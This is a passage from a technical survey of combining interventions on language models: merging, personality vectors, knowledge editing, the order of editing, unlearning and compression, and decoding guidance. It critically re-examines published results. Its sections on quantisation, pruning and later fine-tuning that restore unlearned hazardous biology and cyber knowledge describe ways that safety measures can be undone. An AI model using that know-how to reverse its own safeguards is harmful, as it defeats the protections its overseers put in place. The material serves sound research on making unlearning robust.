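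The table shows some of the results on Llama. Helpfulness is the average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Honesty is the score on a hallucination test. Higher scores are better in every column, so a high score in the last column means few needless refusals.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety (SALAD-Bench) | Avoiding needless refusals (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
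| No further training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Mixed data, simple proportions | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 |
| Mixed data, conflicts filtered out | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Merged, plain task vectors | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 |
| Merged, TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| Merged, TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| Merged, RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

(The paper prints 60.35 for the filtered mixture's helpfulness, but its eight test scores average 60.05.)

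TSVM breaks each layer's weight change into directions, keeps the strongest, and makes the directions from different models orthogonal before adding them. RESM also reweights the directions and keeps more of them in some layers than in others.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging can beat mixing, with an average relative gain of 15.0% for RESM and 10.2% for the best mixture. Most of RESM's gain comes from OR-Bench, where the original model scored only 27.0. They average this test with SALAD-Bench into a single harmlessness score, which hides a trade-off. RESM made the model refuse far fewer harmless requests but lowered its safety score by 1.3 points, while the safety score rose with both mixtures in the table. A company worried about harmful output might prefer the filtered mixture. RESM's clearest advantage is on honesty, where it scored 2.6 points higher.

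TIES did worse than plain addition on honesty and safety, so resolving conflicts weight by weight doesn't guarantee a better merge.

On Mistral, RESM beat the best mixture on helpfulness and both harmlessness tests, but merging lost the benefit of honesty training. Training on honesty data alone raised honesty from 62.2 to 65.2, but all 13 merged models scored below 62.2, including RESM at 61.5. The three mixtures scored about 62.0. One likely reason for the loss is that training on helpfulness and harmlessness alone cut honesty to 50.6.

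These scores also provide a rough test of whether the effects of weight changes add up. If they do, and each effect grows in proportion to the strength of its change, then equally averaging the weights of five models should produce a model whose score is the average of theirs. The table compares that prediction with the scores for simple weight averaging.

| | Llama, predicted | Llama, observed | Mistral, predicted | Mistral, observed |
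|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59.3 | 59.6 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Honesty | 54.7 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Safety | 91.1 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 38.1 | 41.5 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

Seven of the eight observed scores are higher than predicted, and on Llama the merged model was more honest than any of the five models merged into it. The calculation assumes equal weights, and there was only one merge per model, so differences of about a point mean little. Still, the comparison suggests that the low honesty on Mistral comes mainly from the off-target effects of the separate models, diluted by averaging, rather than from a harmful interaction between them. If so, a better merging formula would have limited benefit, and the company would do more good by finding and changing the dataset that damages honesty.

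### Merging five personality traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested whether each trait still responds to its strength setting after merging. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one Big Five trait. GPT then scored the merged models' answers to a personality interview.

With one vector, the correlation between its strength and the trait score was above 0.9. With five vectors at once, the average correlation was 0.575 for plain addition and 0.577 for TIES. It rose to 0.646 with DARE, which randomly sets half of each vector's entries to zero and doubles the others. A prompt describing all five traits reached 0.834, higher than any of the merges.

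Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap, since the ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3. Part of the drop probably comes from testing the combined vectors over a narrower range of strengths, which lowers a correlation even if the vectors don't interfere. The single vectors ran at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, but the researchers limited each of the five in a combination to between 0.1 and 0.4 because the model followed instructions less well when the strengths summed to more than 2. A fairer test would compare each vector alone and in combination over the same range.

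Subtraction also failed to work as intended. In Sun and colleagues' table, all ten subtractions lowered the trait score, although they state that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait. Subtracting the vector for low openness, for example, reduced openness from 4.24 to 3.44 out of 5. The researchers suggest that every vector also contains a general ability to hold a personal conversation, which subtraction removes. Some of the resulting models answered that, as an AI, they had no feelings. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues derive their style changes from the difference between two models trained on contrasting styles, which should cancel whatever the two have in common.

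Sun and colleagues trained their own vectors, but a company that downloads other people's weight changes also risks getting faulty ones. Many public fine-tunes come as LoRA adapters, small files that store a weight change in compressed form. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) rejected two of six candidate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and two of four for Mistral 7B. The faulty Mistral adapters looked normal by the size of their weight changes, and only a check of the base model's version exposed them. A task vector is a difference from one particular set of weights, so adding it to another version of the model may do nothing useful. Even with the Llama adapters that passed, plain task arithmetic and TIES left scores near the baseline, and naive merging lowered them.

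### Why knowledge edits disturb one another

Knowledge edits come closer to meeting the condition for clean addition, because questions about different facts are different inputs. But a deployer may need hundreds or thousands of edits, and the small disturbances from each one accumulate.

Most editing methods treat a layer of the model as a memory. A weight matrix W turns a key k, which represents the subject of a question, into a value v that carries the answer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified form of ROME, an early method that stores a new value v₁ for the key k₁ by adding

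Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

With this change, k₁ retrieves exactly v₁. Now let a second edit correct the value of another key k₂ by an amount r₂. It also shifts the value that k₁ retrieves, by

r₂(k₂ᵀk₁) / (k₂ᵀk₂)

If both keys have length 1, the second correction, r₂, shifts the first fact's value by r₂ times the keys' cosine similarity. Corrections with orthogonal keys don't interfere with each other, but with a cosine similarity of 0.2, the first fact's value moves by a fifth of r₂.

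Small overlaps between keys can add up to a large error over many edits. Suppose every correction has length 1 and every pair of keys has a cosine of 0.02, so each further edit shifts the first fact's value by 0.02. If the shifts point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 2,500 further edits, the first fact's value has moved by about 0.02 × √2,500 = 1, which is the length of a whole correction. If the shifts all pointed the same way, the total would be 0.02 × 2,500 = 50.

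*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that the choice of key strongly affects whether edits hold. Editors normally take the key from the subject of the sentence, such as "France". When the researchers instead took it from the last word of the prompt, often "is", many edits shared nearly the same key. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, 96.8% of the new facts held with subject keys, compared with 54.7% with last-word keys. After 2,000 edits, 95.6% held with subject keys and none with last-word keys.

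Both figures come from a version that protects earlier edits by adding their keys to a penalty on each new update. Without that protection, even subject keys failed completely by 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the edits don't contradict one another, the penalty also keeps the total change to the weights smaller. This helps explain why the penalty preserves both the edited facts and the model's general ability.

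### Null-space editing and its limits

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to protect existing knowledge by restricting where an edit can act. It collects keys K₀ for knowledge that should stay the same and finds a matrix P that sends them all to zero. Every update then has the form ΔP, so

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the old values don't change. Suppose the layer has to keep its response to the key (1, 0). A matrix that turns (a, b) into (0, b) sends this key to zero, so the update can't affect it. The update can still store a fact with the key (0.6, 0.8), by acting on the second number alone. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to earlier edits.

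In practice the guarantee is only approximate. The keys to preserve usually span every direction, so any non-zero update affects at least some of them. AlphaEdit treats the directions in which the keys are weakest as if they were empty. Each edit therefore slightly disturbs old knowledge, and Liu and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits the disturbance was often greater than with MEMIT, an older method without the restriction.

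Their own method, BetaEdit, adds a penalty on the leak and recalculates P every 1,000 edits to cover the facts edited so far. The table gives the percentage of new facts that the model ranked as the most likely answer after facts were edited one at a time. All three methods protected earlier edits.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
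| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J 6B, BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit lasted longest but still damaged the model. Llama's score for preserving unrelated facts fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's original tests, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, the edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 99.3% of cases, close to the published 98.9%. But its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, much as in the original paper, so edits affect related facts well before the model collapses. The method also worked on Qwen 2.5 3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because those models arrange or rescale the edited layers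 differently.

After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. Editing enough facts can therefore damage a model's safety behaviour, even if none of the edits concern safety.

The number of edits at which AlphaEdit breaks is uncertain. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, all four models preferred the new fact only 48% to 49% of the time after 5,000 edits, no better than guessing, but GPT-J preferred it 97.8% of the time after 10,000. Further edits are unlikely to repair a ruined model, so the low figure may be a measurement error, which the researchers do not rule out. *Moir* (2026) reports stable general abilities on Llama 3 after 5,000 sequential edits when AlphaEdit's cut-off for empty directions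 is tuned to each model. On Qwen3, scores on mathematics and coding tests fell almost to zero when Wikipedia text was used to estimate what to preserve, but stayed near their original level with the paper's own choice of text. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two further successors, EvoEdit and LOKI, that extend AlphaEdit's restriction to long series of edits.

An edited model can also score well on the new facts but lose the ability to write coherently. Suresh and Hariharan's edited models often produced incoherent text even though they ranked the new facts correctly. Replacing a faulty text-generation routine improved the unedited models' output but not the edited ones', and the researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or another fault in the code caused the incoherence. Anyone who edits a model should read its replies as well as check its probabilities.

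This evidence suggests that a few hundred edits about different subjects are manageable. But the customer-service company's facts are probably about a handful of its own products, so many of the edits would share a subject and have nearly identical keys, a case Liu and colleagues say their method handles poorly. Return periods and prices also change often, so the company would have to edit the same keys repeatedly. It would do better to put these facts in the prompt.

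## Choosing the order in which interventions are applied

A company might remove some hazardous knowledge from its model in January, correct fifty facts in March and compress the model in June to cut costs. If it had compressed the model first, the corrections might have held better, or the hazardous knowledge might have been harder to remove.

### When order makes no difference

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Adding fixed steering vectors at one layer commutes. Adding task vectors that were all computed from the same original weights also commutes, because it only sums numbers fixed beforehand.

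Removing directions from an activation is different. Suppose the operator removes the same sycophancy vector s = (1, 0) and warmth vector w = (0.8, 0.6) from the activation x = (1, 2) by subtracting its component along each vector in turn.

| | Remove s, then w | Remove w, then s |
|---|---|---|
| After the first removal | (0, 2) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| After the second removal | (−0.96, 1.28) | (0, 0.8) |
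| Left along s | −0.96 | 0 |
| Left along w | 0 | 0.48 |

In both orders, the second removal adds back a component along the first direction, which wouldn't happen if the two directions were orthogonal. When s is removed first, the activation ends up with a component of −0.96 along s, almost as large as the original but with the opposite sign.

Subtracting both original components in one step is no better. This subtracts the overlap between s and w twice, giving (1, 2) − s − 2w = (−1.6, 0.8).

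The remedy is to remove the whole plane that contains both vectors. The operator first finds orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the plane, here q₁ = (1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1), and then computes

x′ = x − (q₁ · x)q₁ − (q₂ · x)q₂

The result has no component along s or w, whichever vector the operator starts from. In two dimensions that leaves only (0, 0), but an activation with thousands of dimensions loses only two of them. The same applies to weight edits that remove directions, such as ProFS. A deployer who makes one such edit against toxicity and another against sycophancy should pool the directions, make them orthogonal and remove them together.

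Order also matters when the operator combines addition with removal. Adding w and then removing s leaves no component along the sycophancy direction s, but removing s before adding w leaves a component of 0.8 along s.

Order can also matter whenever a method computes its change from the model's current state, as happens when setting positions along overlapping vectors and in most weight changes. Pruning removes the weights that matter least at the time, and unlearning by gradient descent computes its updates from the current model's errors. A ROME-style knowledge edit depends on the value the weights retrieve at the time of the edit.

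Suppose a layer answers a question by adding up two weights, (0.5, 0.1). The answer is 0.6, and an edit is meant to raise it to 0.9. The edit splits the missing 0.3 equally, giving (0.65, 0.25). Pruning the smaller weight then leaves an answer of 0.65. If pruning comes first, the weights are (0.5, 0) and the gap is 0.4, so the edit gives (0.7, 0.2). Pruning again to restore the compression leaves an answer of 0.7. This still falls short of 0.9, but by less, because the edit compensated for part of the loss from pruning.

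### Scoring both orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the largest test of order, with 417 combinations of ten methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Each combination paired methods from two of three groups:

- **Knowledge editing:** fine-tuning, LoRA or MEMIT, used to change 50 facts at a time.
- **Unlearning:** gradient ascent (GA), which makes hazardous text less likely; gradient difference (GD), which does the same while also training the model to keep predicting ordinary text; or RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text.
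- **Compression:** pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, or quantisation with GPTQ or AWQ. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits to store.

For each pair, they measured how many edits still worked, how many questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity the model still answered correctly, and its score on MMLU. Random guessing would score about 25% on both multiple-choice tests.

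They summarise each measure with two numbers. Order sensitivity is the size of the order effect, and order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better order:

error = 1 − max(y(A then B), y(B then A))

The formula here uses "max" where the paper's has "min", because the paper's text describes the best case and only "max" fits its results. With MEMIT and GD, for instance, edit success was 0.53 when editing came first and 0.93 when unlearning came first. The published error is 0.07, which is 1 − 0.93, and the sensitivity is 0.40. For hazardous knowledge, where lower is better, the reported error is the lower of the two accuracies.

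The table gives some of the underlying scores in per cent, with the edit-first result before the slash and the unlearn-first result after it. The original model scored 58% on hazardous knowledge and 62% on MMLU.

| Editor and unlearning method | Edit success | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA and GA | 0 / 100 | 28 / 34 | 29 / 36 |
| LoRA and GD | 44 / 100 | 30 / 54 | 45 / 59 |
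| MEMIT and GD | 53 / 93 | 26 / 28 | 36 / 58 |
| LoRA and RMU | 100 / 100 | 30 / 29 | 52 / 56 |
| MEMIT and RMU | 96 / 97 | 29 / 30 | 56 / 56 |

LoRA combined with GA has an order-free error of 0.00 on edit success, a perfect score, but its order sensitivity is 1.0, the worst possible. Even the better order is useless in practice because the model's MMLU score falls to 36%.

A more serious weakness of the error score is that it can combine results from different orders, making a pair look better than it is in either one. For LoRA with GD, the error of 0.00 for edit success comes from unlearning first, while the error of 0.30 for hazardous knowledge comes from editing first. No single order achieves both. If GD comes first, the LoRA edits bring hazardous knowledge back up from 26% to 54%, even though the edited facts are unrelated to it. A deployer should therefore compare all the scores for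 one order with all the scores for the other, instead of picking the best score in each column.

RMU is much easier to combine with editors. Its order sensitivity on edit success was at most 0.01 with any of the three. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute this to narrow targeting, because RMU is meant to act on hazardous inputs and MEMIT on particular facts. RMU also normally changes layer 3 while MEMIT changes layers 4 to 8, but this separation does not explain the result, because order mattered no more when the researchers made both methods change the same layers.

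### Compressing before or after an edit

In these tests, models compressed before editing were compressed again afterwards, because most compressed models have to be decompressed before they can be edited. The second compression can therefore still damage the edit.

| Editor and compression | Edit success, edit first (%) | Edit success, compress first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Wanda removing 45% of weights | 65 | 94 |
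| LoRA, Wanda removing 45% | 37 | 74 |
| MEMIT, Wanda removing 25% | 70 | 95 |
| MEMIT, Wanda removing 35% | 85 | 86 |
| MEMIT, Wanda removing 45% | 75 | 72 |
| Fine-tuning, GPTQ at 4 bits | 79 | 44 |
| LoRA, GPTQ at 4 bits | 58 | 21 |
| MEMIT, GPTQ at 4 bits | 84 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning, AWQ at 4 bits | 95 | 99 |
| LoRA, AWQ at 4 bits | 91 | 100 |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues highlight the combination of MEMIT with 25% pruning, where edit success has an order sensitivity of 0.24 but MMLU differs by at most half a point between the two orders. They conclude that a general benchmark can't show whether interventions combine well.

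That gap may be a fluke. More edits survived when Wanda removed 35% of the weights than when it removed 25%, which makes little sense, and the gap between orders almost vanished at 35%. The gap was also 0.00 on Mistral 7B, 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B and 0.05 on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The conclusion about benchmarks still holds, because with fine-tuning and 45% pruning, MMLU was 52% in both orders while edit success differed by 29 points.

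### Compressing before or after unlearning

Unlearning usually works better before compression. Accuracy on hazardous questions was 27% when RMU unlearning came before 4-bit GPTQ quantisation, and 45% in the reverse order. With GD unlearning and SparseGPT pruning, the figures were 27% and 50%.

GD with quantisation is an exception. With GPTQ, scores on hazardous knowledge were near chance in both orders, but MMLU accuracy was 32% with unlearning first and 56% with quantisation first. GA's results also tended to go the other way, but GA removed too little hazardous knowledge and did too much general damage for its results to be much of a guide to order.

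| Pair | Usual best order | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning and editing | Prune, then edit | Mostly little difference with MEMIT |
| GPTQ and editing | Edit, then quantise | Little difference with MEMIT |
| AWQ and editing | Quantise, then edit | Little difference with MEMIT |
| Compression and unlearning | Unlearn, then compress | Quantise first with GD |
| Editing and unlearning | Unlearn, then edit | Either order with RMU; neither works for LoRA with GD |

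### Three interventions in six orders

The better order for each pair of interventions is a poor guide to the best order for three. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied Wanda at 25% sparsity, RMU and MEMIT in all six orders to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. All scores are percentages.

| Order | Base: edit success | Base: hazardous knowledge | Base: MMLU | Instruct: edit success | Instruct: hazardous knowledge | Instruct: MMLU |
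|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, unlearn, edit | 99.2 | 30.8 | 56.4 | 86.7 | 31.5 | 57.6 |
| Prune, edit, unlearn | 95.9 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 99.1 | 34.7 | 59.1 |
| Edit, prune, unlearn | 99.5 | 27.6 | 54.6 | 94.6 | 27.0 | 54.3 |
| Edit, unlearn, prune | 99.5 | 28.0 | 54.2 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 54.6 |
| Unlearn, prune, edit | 93.0 | 28.2 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 26.4 | 53.8 |
| Unlearn, edit, prune | 94.7 | 28.2 | 54.3 | 74.8 | 26.3 | 54.5 |

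The researchers recommend compressing first, then unlearning, and editing last. This conflicts with their advice for combining only two interventions, which is to unlearn before compressing. The recommendation also fits the base model better than the instruction-tuned one, where the two orders that end with editing kept only 86% to 87% of the edits.

Unlearning, then pruning, then editing is the order that follows all the pairwise preferences, but it had the lowest MMLU score on both models and the lowest edit success on the base model.

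On both models, the two orders that begin with pruning kept the most general knowledge and also the most hazardous knowledge. Choosing an order therefore partly means trading off capability against forgetting. If removing hazardous knowledge matters most, editing, then pruning, then unlearning looks like the best compromise. It kept at least 94% of edits and left hazardous knowledge close to the guessing level.

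### How quantisation can reverse unlearning

A later step can undo most of an earlier one. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models forget news articles and the Harry Potter books, then quantised them. With unlearning methods that also protect general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

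Rounding explains how this can happen. In the simple form that Zhang and colleagues describe, quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is only 0.00625, the two values round to different numbers, and most of the change survives.

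*QUAIL* (2026) notes that a change smaller than half a step has a significant chance of disappearing when the weights are rounded. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, the chance that a small change crosses one is its size divided by the step size Δ, or 20% in this example. Unlearning methods are designed to make small changes because larger ones damage the rest of the model.

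*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that unlearning changed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B by amounts 47 to 828 times smaller than the 4-bit quantization step. With changes that small, only about 0.1% to 2% of the weights would round to a new value. Those weights would each move by a whole step, though, so some of the unlearning could survive quantization.

In this study, quantisation brought back a modest amount of the removed knowledge, raising accuracy on hazardous biology questions by up to 5 points according to the abstract and by 6 to 7 according to the introduction. The methods that withstood quantisation had mostly removed very little to begin with, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Sadhu and colleagues propose confining unlearning to about 3% of the weights and enlarging any change to them that is too small to survive rounding. With their method,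 accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by another 4 points after quantisation.

Quantisation doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, accuracy on hazardous questions stayed at 29% when AWQ followed RMU, and fell from 26% to 24% when it followed GD. One possible reason for GD's result is its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would change the weights more because it is five times the peak rate in the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a higher learning rate only on the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted data, but they found this method very sensitive to its settings.

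Newer unlearning methods are also more robust to quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that changing only about 0.1% of the weights reduced recovery.

Pruning, like quantisation, can undo unlearning. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues unlearned with GD and then pruned with Wanda, accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 26% to 35% with a quarter of the weights removed, and to 46% with 45% removed. A model pruned by 45% without any unlearning scored 50%, so pruning at that level had reversed most of the unlearning. When SparseGPT was used to remove 45% of the weights instead, the unlearned model scored only 28%.

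### How later fine-tuning can reverse unlearning

A company that downloads an unlearned model may well fine-tune it for its own work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Zephyr 7B in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. The unlearning method RMU had cut the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 32%. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the unlearned model on six unrelated tasks, including school mathematics and sorting news stories by topic. Accuracy on the biology questions averaged 58% during that training, so most of the lost accuracy returned.

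In a separate test on news articles, unlearning reduced a score for word-for-word copying from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning the model on a commonsense reasoning task then raised the score back to 57.3.

Wang and colleagues add a penalty during unlearning that makes the model less responsive to later training on an unrelated task. With it, accuracy on the hazardous questions averaged 35% during later fine-tuning. The penalty also worked for tasks that were not used in training. In a test on Llama 3 8B, it lengthened unlearning from 15 minutes to nearly two hours.

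The size of the rebound varies with the model and the method. On Llama 3 8B, the unlearning method NPO cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 72% to 27%, and later fine-tuning raised it only to 39%. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also found that unlearned models stayed well below the original model's accuracy after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. That text came from the set meant to preserve general ability, so fine-tuning on it may have been a milder test than fine-tuning on a new task.

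*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a useful control for such tests, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Harmless fine-tuning shouldn't teach that model the missing facts, so if the same fine-tuning restores them in the unlearned model, unlearning probably hadn't removed them.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns. Unlearning may make a model less likely to express the knowledge while leaving intact the structure that earlier training built. Training on related text could then act on that structure and bring the knowledge back, even if the text contains none of the deleted examples. The theory only covers knowledge gained through fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why hazardous knowledge learned in the original training returns.

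Later weight changes may also weaken safety training. Wang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which fine-tuning and similar changes undermined earlier alignment, and Suresh and Hariharan saw scores on a refusal test fall after thousands of knowledge edits. A company that fine-tunes a model for, say, a warmer tone should therefore repeat its refusal tests afterwards.

### Predicting a conflict without running it

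Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since three interventions have six possible orders and five have 120. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a way to predict conflicts from a description of each intervention. The paper studies image classifiers, and its interventions are defences against problems such as tampered training data, privacy leaks and model theft.

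A later defence can interfere with an earlier one by overriding its changes or by removing something it relies on. Watermarking is an example of the second problem. An owner can mark a model by training it to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a white patch, which later helps to prove ownership. This watermark is a backdoor, a hidden trigger of the kind an attacker might plant, so a later defence that removes backdoors will remove it too. On a set of clothing images, the watermark worked 99.9% of the time by itself, but only 10.2% of the time after fine-tuning to remove backdoors, about the same as in a model that was never watermarked.

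Their method, Def\Con, asks up to four questions about an earlier defence A and a later defence B:

1. Do A and B act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does B change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does A rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, predict that they are compatible.
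4. Does B protect against that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible if they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which averages a method's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

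| | Def\Con | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 combinations from earlier studies | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new combinations | 86% | 36% |

Def\Con initially scored 81% on the new combinations. Its score rose to 86% after the researchers found settings that removed one conflict it had failed to predict. It still missed two of the seven remaining conflicts, but it did not flag any of the new compatible pairs as conflicts.

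The simpler rule is a weak baseline, because calling every pair compatible would score 50%. The tests also provide little evidence about the first cause of conflict. The researchers left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, all of which Def\Con predicts will conflict. In the pairs they tested, every conflict Def\Con predicted came from question 4.

Question 2 is too strict for language models, where a deployer often makes several weight changes after training. Taken literally, it implies a conflict whenever the second intervention changes the model itself. But RMU and MEMIT both change the weights, and they work together in either order.

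Questions 3 and 4 are more helpful if the deployer counts as a "weakness" anything the first intervention needs in order to keep working. Unlearning through tiny weight changes depends on those changes surviving, so rounding the weights coarsely could undo it. A steering vector depends on the model's activations keeping roughly the same meaning, so any later change to the weights could make it less effective.

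For the customer-service company, this suggests finishing all the weight changes before building any steering vectors. Suppose it wants a ProFS edit against toxicity, a 4-bit model, and vectors for honesty and conciseness. It could make the toxicity edit, quantise the model, and check that toxicity is still low. It would then build both vectors from the quantised model's activations and tune their strengths on that model. None of these studies tested steering vectors in this way, but the vectors take little compute to rebuild, whereas redoing an edit or an unlearning run can mean starting again from the original weights. The company should therefore keep a full-precision copy of the model from before each weight change.

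## Combining prompts and decoding guidance with other controls

Prompts and decoding guidance don't change the weights, so a deployer can add them after any weight change and remove them at any time. Several guides can act on the same token, and one prompt can hold several instructions. Both methods can also be used with a steering vector or a fine-tuned model, though researchers have measured those combinations much less often.

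### Adding guides to the model's own probabilities

Decoding guidance compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of one or more guides. A guide can be a second model trained on text with the wanted trait, or the same model under a different prompt. If a token has probability p₀ without guidance and pᵢ under guide i, its guided probability p is given by

log p = log p₀ + Σ λᵢ(log pᵢ − log p₀) + constant

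The weight λᵢ sets the strength of guide i, and a negative weight pushes the model away from it. The constant is the same for every token and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the customer-service assistant has to refuse a refund, and its reply can begin with one of only three tokens. One guide favours polite replies and the other favours short ones, each with a weight of 1.

| First token | No guide | Politeness guide | Brevity guide | Both guides |
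|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obviously" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each guide halves the probability of "Obviously", so together they quarter it. One guide doubles the probability of "Unfortunately" and the other halves it, so together they leave it unchanged. The effects here add exactly in log-probability, but not in probability. Each guide alone lowers the probability of "Obviously" by 0.20, so adding both changes to the original 0.40 would give 0.00, but the actual probability with both guides is 0.10. The same calculation for "Unfortunately" gives 0.30, but the actual probability is 0.20.

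Token probabilities must also sum to 1, so making one token more likely leaves less probability for the others. If both weights rise to 2, the guides' adjustments to "Unfortunately" still cancel, but its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.14 because "No" has become more likely. The first token then affects every later one. A reply's politeness and length depend on many token choices, so adding log-probabilities doesn't guarantee additive effects on behaviour.

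### From one attribute to several

An early version of this method used two guides for one attribute. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) guided GPT-2 Large towards a model trained on non-toxic comments and away from one trained on toxic comments, with weights of +2 and −2. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. With the toxic guide alone, the chance was 19% and perplexity was 52. Adding the non-toxic guide therefore improved both scores, probably because the subtraction cancels the online-comment style that the two guides share. The researchers noted that the formula could take more guides, but they didn't test this.

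Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, extended the idea to formulas that mix several prompted versions of a model with classifiers. Their union operator can restrict a negative guide to the tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the ordinary model does. After the paper's normalisation, subtracting a toxic guide this way with a coefficient of 0.96 gives λ = −24 on those tokens and no change on the rest.

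They also tested a toxicity classifier alone and together with the union guide. The normalisation gives the classifier the same effective weight in both cases, so the average toxicity scores can be compared to test whether the effects are additive.

| Model | No guidance | Union guide | Classifier | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.288 | 0.201 | 0.234 | 0.172 | 0.147 |
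| Pythia 12B | 0.264 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.118 |
| MPT 7B | 0.269 | 0.193 | 0.241 | 0.174 | 0.165 |

Using both controls together always worked better than using either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Multiplying the proportional reductions predicts values of 0.163, 0.137 and 0.173, which are closer to the results than the predictions from adding the effects. Perplexity rose by at most about one point.

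Those two controls share an aim, but in another test Dekoninck and colleagues combined guides for different attributes, such as happiness, simplicity and formality. Most attributes increased almost linearly with their share of the total weight. Raising one guide's weight shrinks the others' shares, but the main results plot each attribute only against its own weight, so they don't show how the other attributes changed. Guidance also slows generation. A formula that needed four model runs per token took 97 milliseconds per token, compared with 25 for the ordinary model. Postponing some of the runs and checking several tokens at once cut this to between 43 and 46.

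*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the clearest test of combining two different attributes. Its method, TRACE, considers how the text might continue, because a harmless word can begin a toxic sentence. The researchers first train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model's text. For each attribute, every token has a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The simpler model's structure lets TRACE calculate the exact average score over all possible continuations of each candidate next token. TRACE then multiplies that token's probability by the average.

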